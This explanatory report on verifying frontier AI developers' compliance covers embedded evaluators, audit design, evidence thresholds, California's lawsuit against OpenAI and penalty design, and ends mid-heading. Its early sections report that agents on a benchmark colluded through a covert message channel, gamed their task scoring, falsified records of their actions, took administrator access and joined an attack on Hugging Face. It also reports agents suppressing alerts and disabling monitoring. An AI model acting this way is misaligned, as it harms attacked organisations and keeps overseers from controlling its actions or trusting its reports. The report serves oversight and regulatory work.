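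In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark, which tests whether they can attack flawed software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Faults in the benchmark made some agents' tasks impossible, and while looking for ways to cheat, these agents discovered that they could leave each other messages through a shared internal system.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool the program that scored their tasks. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. METR concluded that they seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the scoring worked, not for the answers. About 95 per cent of the agents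 involved ran on the internal prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate, so a regulator can't use the report as evidence that OpenAI has solved the problem.

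The evaluators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits, because of gaps in the data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. After the evaluators pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

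To check the new set, the evaluators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. This check is useful for any examiner who receives records selected by the company. With a sample of 100, however, even a perfect result rules out only gaps above about 3 per cent.

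They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't query the prototype, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's infrastructure themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for any further data.

More unusually, agents had successfully falsified the record of something they did in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases the evaluators found were small experiments and easy to spot. The evaluators saw no agent succeed in deleting or rewriting its records afterwards, but they couldn't rule this out, because agents later gained administrator permissions on part of the system. When agents can alter their own logs, an auditor should look for a second record that the agents can't reach.

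The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the evaluators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, the same model that some of the attacking agents ran on. Sol made mistakes and often accepted an agent's own account of what it had done. METR didn't notice Sol lying but isn't confident that its evaluators would have caught it. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in API credits for the analysis free of charge, but METR took no payment for the work.

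OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report except the scope and terms of the work. It also limited that report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the evaluators' private report had more than 100. The evaluators could still tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they said it had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted.

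METR also admits that while drafting the report, it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions, but a regulator should remember that investigators who need a company's permission to return have a reason to be tactful.

### Checking that a safeguard works

METR and Redwood had meanwhile each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI's programming agents may also have been able to get around their restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards,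 but the evaluators haven't verified this.

An auditor who looked only at OpenAI's records might have found the monitoring running as the company intended. An audit, like the outside review of "procedural compliance" that Anthropic promised in its framework, can check whether a company followed a procedure without checking whether the procedure works.

Suppose a company promises that a person will review every warning about its agents within 24 hours. An auditor examines the logs of 500 warnings and finds that someone reviewed each in time, so the company kept its promise. The logs can't show her what share of violations the system catches, so she stages 40 violations without telling the reviewers. The monitoring software flags 30 of them and the reviewers dismiss 18 of those as harmless, which leaves 12 caught, or 30 per cent. With so few staged violations, the true rate could be anywhere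 from about 18 to 45 per cent, but even at the top of that range the system misses more than half.

Anthropic has acknowledged a similar gap. The company reviews its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but Charnock and colleagues note that it hasn't measured how well these reviews work, and that some problematic tasks got through. An auditor could also have truthfully certified that Anthropic ran its automated tests on an experimental model called Hacker-Opus, but those tests found no severe misalignment in the model, even though it showed a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

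The legal duty determines which check a regulator needs. Records of what staff did can often show that a developer ignored its own framework under SB 53. But it would be hard to judge whether a developer had mitigated systemic risks under Article 55 without knowing how well its measures work.

### Terms for embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues list seven things that a company and its evaluators should decide in advance: what to examine, how to gather information, how long to stay, when to come, what terms to work under, what to publish, and whom to tell about a serious problem. They recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the models' alignment, meaning whether the models behave as their developer intends.

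Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to give reasons for refusing anything else they asked for. They would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it. The evaluators could say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board or another oversight body, then to a government agency if that failed.

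None of the assessments so far came close to this. All three were short. In the monitoring review at OpenAI, the evaluators gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. Readers of the summary therefore can't reliably tell how much is missing.

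In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October.

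By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms would improve on those of its summer monitoring review.

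Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced this, it hadn't settled what Faculty could see or how Faculty would report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it could approve Faculty's reports before publication, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei promised.

### Assurance levels and audit laws

Readers learn very little about an audit's thoroughness from a headline saying that a company "passed an independent audit". In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make an audit's thoroughness clearer. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous verification designed to withstand deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level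 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The level of access affects how much a clean result should reassure a regulator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is in breach, and that 95 per cent of compliant companies would pass an audit. If 70 per cent of companies in breach would also pass, a clean result lowers the probability of a breach only to about 8 per cent. If only 20 per cent of them would pass a more searching audit, a clean result lowers it to about 2 per cent.

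Illinois now requires audits under SB 315, which says large frontier developers must "annually retain a third party" to audit independently whether they comply with the relevant section of the act. That section also requires developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of their safeguards. An auditor could confirm that a developer has published this description without testing any safeguards herself, so the value of these audits will depend heavily on how much work auditors think the law requires.

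Two California bills took other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register can help expose bad auditors, but companies could still choose and pay their own.

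### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. A factory could stop hiring an auditor whose readings caused it trouble.

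The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians secretly repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. More honest reports led factories to pollute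 less, probably because owners expected the regulator to act on them.

The researchers introduced several reforms together, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each contributed. Some would be harder to copy in AI. A second team would need weeks of access to repeat an embedded assessment, while a technician can simply return to a chimney and measure it again. Random assignment works better when there are many auditors, but few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer. Still, the experiment gives good reason to doubt audits in which the company picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract.

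METR avoids part of this conflict by refusing payment, but it still relies on companies to give it access. The Commission's evaluations are closer to the reformed system in Gujarat because the Commission chooses the experts and the provider can't refuse them. A state with compulsory audits could do something similar by collecting fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. It could then send a second team to repeat a small part of some audits without warning.

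### Secrecy, security and cost

During the monitoring review, OpenAI used some of the protections against leaks described earlier. Its staff accompanied the evaluators, who used company devices that never left the premises. Some other professions accept similar limits. In American patent cases, opposing experts may have to read source code on a secured computer without taking copies, and certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

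Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a rule is understandable, but with so few qualified evaluators, it could leave some developers without any. It would also make it harder for evaluators to notice when one company's practices are much weaker than another's.

Supervision doesn't help when an evaluator can't explain why a model is dangerous without revealing details of its training that the company considers valuable secrets. One solution, as with redacted disclosures, is to give a regulator the full version of the report.

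Security is also a reasonable concern, because attackers can target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which gave access to public models, and later probed its public infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. This risk is mostly a reason to bring evaluators on site, since remote access to a model's weights or internal systems means sending credentials over the internet to an organisation with weaker defences.

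Companies also fear that assessments could cause them legal trouble. After a data breach at Capital One, an American court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned companies to this risk while protecting those that refuse to take part. That is a good argument for making assessments compulsory. They also suggest that agreements could let a company withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would let a company suppress the findings the public most needs. Evaluators should at least be free to say that the company withdrew.

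The expense is modest for the largest developers. The analysis at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing over six days, plus staff time. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an assessment that prevented one such incident could easily pay for itself. Standard contracts would save some time, and companies could reuse some of the evidence in the reports on internal use that California already requires.

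The shortage of evaluators will be harder to fix. A researcher who spends a month inside one company can't spend that month testing another company's model before release. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which should help it hire, but continuous assessments at several developers would need many more people than the one or two who carried out each monitoring review.

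## Deciding whether the evidence supports a finding of breach

Suppose a regulator has reviewed test results, a system card, internal records and two interviews, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a developer broke the law. That easily justifies sending the company more questions, but probably not a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, because four in ten such fines would punish a developer that had not broken the law.

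### How sure the regulator has to be

The regulator could find a breach that didn't happen, or miss one that did. Let *p* be the probability of a breach, *W* the cost of a wrong finding and *M* the cost of a missed breach. If she finds a breach, her expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*, since she is wrong only if the company complied. If she doesn't, her expected cost is *p* × *M*. She should therefore find a breach when:

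*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrong finding does three times as much harm as a missed breach, the threshold for a finding is a 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent, probability of breach. If a missed breach counts as 1 unit of harm, a finding at 80 per cent has an expected harm of 0.6, against 0.8 for making no finding. At 70 per cent the figures are 0.9 and 0.7, so the regulator should not make a finding.

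A mistaken finding of breach costs the company money and damages its reputation, and it may make other companies less willing to disclose their problems. If the regulator misses a breach, the danger remains and competitors learn that they can take the same risk. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but colleagues who disagree about a case can at least check whether they disagree about the evidence or about the harms.

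The table uses invented cost ratios to show how the threshold changes with the step the regulator is considering.

| Step | Cost of acting wrongly : cost of wrongly holding back | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Send a request for information | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| Examine the model and the company's systems | 1 : 2 | 33% |
| Start formal proceedings | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Impose a large fine | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Delay a model's release for a month because it may help someone make a pandemic pathogen | 1 : 19 | 5% |

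A regulator needs little evidence to request information, because answering takes a compliant company some staff time and may clear it. The regulator needs even less evidence to delay a release, though this could be a far greater burden on the company, because the aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

Officials sometimes state a conclusion when they announce an investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Alabama demanded information from OpenAI. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) already blames the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California was more careful when it served a subpoena around the start of October. Rob Bonta said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks should be held accountable, and that his office would determine "if that is the case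 here" (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### Combining strong and weak evidence

An investigator combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds of a breach by each likelihood ratio in turn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, a company promised an independent review before releasing a model, and the investigator starts with a 10 per cent probability that the company skipped it.

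| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | 1 | 10% |
| The system card names no outside reviewer | 6 | 40% |
| An employee says the launch went ahead without a review | 8 | 84% |
| A reviewer confirms the work and supplies access logs from before the launch | 1/16 | 25% |

After the employee's report, the probability is above the 75 per cent threshold for a fine. But the investigator can easily ask the company and the reviewer a question, and the answer lowers the probability to 25 per cent. She should therefore ask for the obvious missing evidence before deciding, even when she already has enough to act.

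The multiplication also assumes that the system card and the employee are independent sources. If the company had kept the review confidential, that could explain both the card's omission and the employee's mistake, and the two together would be weaker evidence than the table implies.

News coverage makes this problem worse. Suppose an incident report has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the probability of breach from 10 to about 31 per cent. If three newspapers repeat the report and the investigator counts each article separately, she will multiply by 4 three times, get about 88 per cent, and fine the company on the basis of one report.

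A coalition of fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states' concern shows that the incident matters politically, but it isn't independent evidence of what happened inside OpenAI. Retelling can also add errors. The announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but most of the agents ran on an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release. Hugging Face's own server records would be a much more useful second source because OpenAI didn't write them.

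### What a court asks instead

American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. This resembles the 50 per cent threshold the formula gives when the two mistakes are equally bad. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which reflects the view that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

But a regulator can't decide whether there was a breach from her probability estimate alone. A judge can't lower the standard of proof on the grounds that missing a breach would be disastrous. Courts also want evidence about the company in front of them, so an investigator may sensibly start from the fact that 10 per cent of similar companies break a rule, but that figure would prove little at trial.

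A plaintiff also has to prove every part of a claim. Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Suppose the Commission thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that a provider broke the rule, and an 80 per cent chance that it was at least negligent if it did. The probability that both are true is 68 per cent, which is below the 75 per cent threshold even though each figure is above it on its own. In competition cases, EU courts have given companies the benefit of any doubt left by the Commission's evidence, and they may well do the same with AI fines.

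The threshold formula therefore helps an authority decide whether to ask, investigate or sue. Once it has sued, the court applies its own standard.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

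California's central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about it. Bonta alleges that during training and experiments, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards that it uses in its public models, and that it missed obvious signs of agents escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

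The state also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that the agents allegedly entered foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

Bonta makes two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is directly under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, and none of the news reports on the case mentions that law. However, the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so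 the first claim could still involve SB 53.

Smalley reports the state's claim that OpenAI flouted its own policies. SB 53 would be an obvious law to use for this allegation, because it penalises a large developer for flouting policies in its safety framework. The Midas Project's allegations about missing safeguards and risk tiers would also fit SB 53 better than they fit this lawsuit.

The state may have preferred the other laws because of their remedies. It wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, make OpenAI return money and give up profits, and impose a $2,500 penalty on each defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the court orders would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

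### The evidence behind each allegation

A complaint contains what the plaintiff hopes to prove, and the plaintiff may know some parts of it much better than others. In a separate case over ChatGPT's safety, the Florida Attorney General was unusually clear about which parts the state knew first-hand. The state alleges OpenAI's public statements from "personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the rest but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

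California's allegations also rest on evidence of very different strength.

| Allegation | Reported evidence | What the state still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Agents entered other organisations' systems without permission | The incidents themselves; OpenAI has acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face | What happened in the other incidents, and why OpenAI is legally responsible |
| OpenAI often lost control of its agents | OpenAI's own disclosure to Bonta's office of more than 80 cases during testing | How serious each case was |
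| OpenAI knew its testing was unsafe | Its public warnings about AI cyberattacks; alleged signs of earlier escapes | Who saw those signs, when, and what they did |
| OpenAI misled the public | Its assurances about safeguards, compared with its later disclosures | What it knew when it gave the assurances |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Its replies to the state's subpoenas | What the subpoenas required, and whether OpenAI had lawful objections |

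The agents' actions are output evidence, but they come from incidents during testing. Much of the rest comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. None of the evidence comes from asking a public model questions.

International Business Times UK points out that the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reporting and isn't a count of confirmed cyberattacks. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more cases than one that barely looks, so a high count could indicate weak control, good monitoring or both. The state could learn more from how quickly OpenAI stopped each case and whether the same fault recurred.

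OpenAI's public warnings about AI cyberattacks are weak evidence that it knew its own test environment was unsafe, because a careful company would have issued them too. If an engineer had reported an escape in June and a manager had allowed the tests to continue, that would be much stronger evidence, but the state would need internal messages or witnesses to prove that this happened.

Timing matters just as much for the deception claim. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI allegedly gave an assurance that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's early October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its finding a month later that models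 become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures suggest that earlier assurances were wrong, but they don't show that OpenAI knew this at the time, since it may have discovered the problems afterwards.

The state says OpenAI has made such questions hard to answer. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state complains that OpenAI replied to the subpoenas mostly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and some redacted messages to outsiders. If accurate, this is a good reason for a court to order OpenAI to hand over more. It is a much weaker basis for inferring what the missing records contain, because companies facing a lawsuit often disclose as little as their lawyers think they can.

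OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. It points out that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found.

These replies don't answer the main allegation. Repairs made after July can't show that the safeguards were adequate before July, though they could persuade a judge that further orders are unnecessary. The point about other companies is stronger, because if careful developers also lose control of agents, an escape alone is weaker evidence of negligence. But a whole industry can be careless, so OpenAI would do better to show that it took precautions that should have worked.

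### The EU's questions and models still in testing

The European Commission has asked about the same incidents but hasn't accused OpenAI of a breach. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reports that in October the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, following advice from its panel of scientific experts. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, told the panel on 9 October that Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators had also lost control of agents. Her statement gives some support to OpenAI's claim about the rest of the industry.

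The Commission asked both companies for more details in November. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the questions cover how many incidents took place, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also wants information about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could help it decide whether to evaluate a model itself.

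Before the Commission can find a breach over the Hugging Face attack, it has to establish that the Act applied. Some legal experts told Punto Informatico that the Act covers only models already on the market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official believes happened in the Hugging Face attack.

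The Act's wording offers little support for that interpretation, although it would stop a developer from avoiding the Act by keeping its most dangerous model inside the company. A model that escapes during a test hasn't obviously been "placed on the market", and OpenAI didn't set out to test the agents in real-world conditions. The Commission may have a simpler argument about the roughly 5 per cent of agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market, it would find it harder to invoke the exclusion for unreleased models.

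More evidence about what the agents did can't settle this dispute. Suppose the Commission is 90 per cent sure that the facts would amount to a breach if the Act applied, and gives its interpretation a 60 per cent chance of surviving in court. The chance that it has an enforceable case is then 54 per cent. It can reasonably keep asking questions, but a fine would be a considerable risk.

### Penalties and the chance of getting caught

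Companies are more likely to comply if a breach doesn't pay. Suppose a company gains $50 million by skipping a month of safety tests, and authorities punish one such breach in five. Five breaches would bring in $250 million and lead to one penalty, so the penalty must exceed $250 million. In general, if *G* is the gain and *q* is the chance of punishment, the penalty must exceed *G*/*q*.

If the court also takes back the gain, the penalty can be somewhat smaller. The company keeps $200 million from the four breaches that go unpunished, so a penalty above that amount is enough. This is one reason California's demand that OpenAI give up profits could matter more than the $2,500 penalties.

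The laws differ widely in how close they come to $250 million. The table includes the penalty Florida is seeking in its own case, which PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports.

| Law or case | Maximum penalty | What it would take to exceed $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | More than 250 violations |
| California's lawsuit | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | More than 100,000 violations by one defendant |
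| Florida's lawsuit | $10,000 per violation | More than 25,000 violations |
| Article 101 of the AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Turnover above about $8.3 billion |

If a developer has a one-in-five chance of being punished, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation deters only breaches that would gain the developer less than $200,000. A frontier developer could easily gain more than that by releasing a model a day early. The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, for instance whether a company that skips a promised test for three models commits one violation or three.

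The same uncertainty affects the lawsuit against OpenAI. If the court counted each of the 80 reported cases once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted every person who saw a misleading statement, the total could be far higher.

Article 101 can deter much larger breaches, because the maximum fine rises with the developer's turnover. The maximum is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion and €30 million for one with a turnover of €1 billion. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so it can't impose the maximum simply because breaches are hard to detect.

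A regulator can achieve the same deterrence with smaller penalties if she punishes a larger share of breaches. If authorities discover 40 per cent of breaches but can prove only half of those, the chance of punishment is the one in five given above. If better records let them prove every breach they discover, the chance doubles and the necessary penalty falls to $125 million. Raising the penalty instead would make a wrong finding more harmful. If a wrong finding became nine times as harmful as a miss, the threshold would rise from 75 to 90 per cent, and the regulator would no longer punish some breaches that she would have punished at the lower threshold.

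The arithmetic leaves out other consequences, such as lost customers and court orders that delay a product. These may deter a large developer more than a $1 million penalty. Like the penalty, they depend on somebody discovering the breach.

### Improving verification in California

California has had difficulty getting answers from OpenAI partly because of how SB 53 works. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains the approach behind the law. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

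SB 53 gives officials no inspection powers of their own, so it does much more for the first half than the second. Ziosi and her co-authors recommend that California strengthen the system of organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

They identify several choices that California still has to make, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in these choices. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

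Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). Such staff could ask a company for a particular log instead of "all relevant documents" and could notice when the reply leaves something out.

European campaigners want the same kind of capacity. Uuk describes an open letter in which three organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to verify what developers claim about their computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, impose fines or remove models from the market.

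Verification staff would have to choose which incidents to examine first. If Bonta's office obtained full records of OpenAI's 80 cases but could study only ten, it would probably pick the most serious ones to build its lawsuit. Those ten would be a poor guide to OpenAI's usual practice, because the worst cases are likely to be those where the controls failed most badly. To learn how often OpenAI ignored a warning, the office would need to pick some cases at random and check that the list of 80 was complete.

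## Writing rules whose breach is easier to detect

Legislators can write rules whose breaches leave clearer evidence. If a law forbids a developer to release a model before an outside reviewer has signed a dated report, an investigator can ask to see the report. If the law only requires the developer to review each model "appropriately", the investigator also has to persuade a court that the review fell short.

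People who want enforceable rules often ask for simple ones. "Simple" can mean that a rule has few conditions, is worded precisely or covers something outsiders can observe, and these properties help investigators in different ways.

### Few conditions, precise wording and an observable subject

A breach is easier to prove when it depends on fewer conditions, because the investigator may be wrong about each one. If she is 90 per cent sure that each condition is met, independently of the others, she can be 81 per cent sure that two are met but only 59 per cent sure that five are.

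When a rule is worded precisely, people who agree on the facts also agree on whether it was breached. When the wording is imprecise, they can still disagree, as OpenAI and the Midas Project did over which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex's "high" cyber rating required, though both accepted the rating. A rule's subject is observable if outsiders can see or measure it without relying on the company's account.

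A rule can be simple, precise or observable without being all three. "Frontier models must be safe" has a single condition, but it is vague and nobody can observe safety directly. "At least five people must vote on every release" is short and precise, but outsiders cannot see the vote. "A chatbot must be polite to customers" covers behavior every customer can see, but customers will disagree about what counts as polite. The EU's template for training-content summaries asks for many details, but anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

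Making a rule more precise can make a breach harder to establish. A duty to test every "new" model is short, but it leaves unclear whether a model with a few retrained weights is new. A legislature could define "new" by the size of the change, the tools added and the date of the last test, but an investigator would then have to establish three more facts.

Even a rule with all three properties can fail. Volkswagen evaded a precise limit on gases that anyone with the right equipment could measure, because regulators measured them only in an official test.

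### When to decide what the law requires

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) uses economics to analyze when the content of a law should be decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, lawmakers decide in advance what conduct is allowed. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court or regulator decides after someone has acted.

Rules are more attractive than standards when the law will apply often. A rule is usually more expensive to write, because lawmakers have to do the research first. But using a standard is usually more expensive, because each company has to work out what the law expects and each court has to decide afterwards.

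Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule on pre-release testing costs $10 million to write and $50,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $500,000 to apply. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $450,000 per model, so it breaks even after 20 models, which takes a year if five developers each release four models a year. But if the tests go out of date after six months, the regulator will have applied the rule to only 10 models, at a total cost of $10.5 million, compared with $6 million for the standard.

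Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that has to wait for a judge to decide whether "reasonable" testing meant two weeks or two months may test too little or delay a harmless product.

The number of conditions in a law doesn't determine whether it is a rule or a standard. A legislature can write a rule with twenty exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard by looking at a single fact, so rules need not be as crude as critics often complain. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) also treats the degree of detail and the time at which lawmakers supply it as two distinct features. Comparing a one-line rule with a standard that takes everything into account changes both at once.

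Standards are also weaker when the developer knows more than the regulator. Under a duty to take reasonable precautions, a developer can claim that a test would cost $20 million and delay its release by two months, and the regulator may be unable to check. If a rule requires the test, the developer gains nothing by exaggerating the cost once the rule is in place, though it may still exaggerate while lawmakers are writing the rule.

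### The case for flexible standards while knowledge is immature

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) accepts that specific rules are easier to check and cheaper to enforce. It still recommends that governments start mostly with high-level principles for frontier AI, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and replace them with more specific rules as best practices emerge.

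Schuett and colleagues argue mainly that nobody yet knows which precautions work well enough to make compulsory. For example, companies have long trained models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding answers that people prefer. More recent research suggests changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. A law that required the older method could discourage developers from improving on it. Schuett and colleagues suggest that standard-setting bodies instead specify an objective, such as how well a model must resist attempts to get around its safeguards.

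They want some rules to be specific, and they think governments can already set out which categories of information developers must report about their models. Reporting rules are a sensible place to start, because a regulator can decide what to ask before knowing what the answer should be.

The proposal also depends on close supervision. Regulators would need access to information, enough expertise to judge a company's safety argument, and powers to correct bad practices. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. California adopted much of the proposal's flexibility in SB 53 without the inspection powers, so its officials have a harder job than regulators would under the proposal. The EU is closer to the proposal, with a general duty in the AI Act, a more detailed voluntary code, and powers to examine a model.

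Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions and say that anyone who rejects them may reasonably prefer more rules. One assumption is that regulators find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed requirements. That is plausible, but judging can also take a lot of work. The three evaluators at OpenAI needed six days for a single incident, and they did not judge its safeguards.

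Another assumption is that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Schuett and colleagues admit that this could support either principles or rules. A company that puts profit before safety may choose a convenient reading of a principle, or follow the letter of a rule while looking for loopholes.

American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. Regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants and moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and hadn't prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But the first regulators knew more about nuclear technology than industry did, because the American military had developed it. AI regulators are starting with much less expertise than the companies they regulate.

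### What happened when banks used their own risk models

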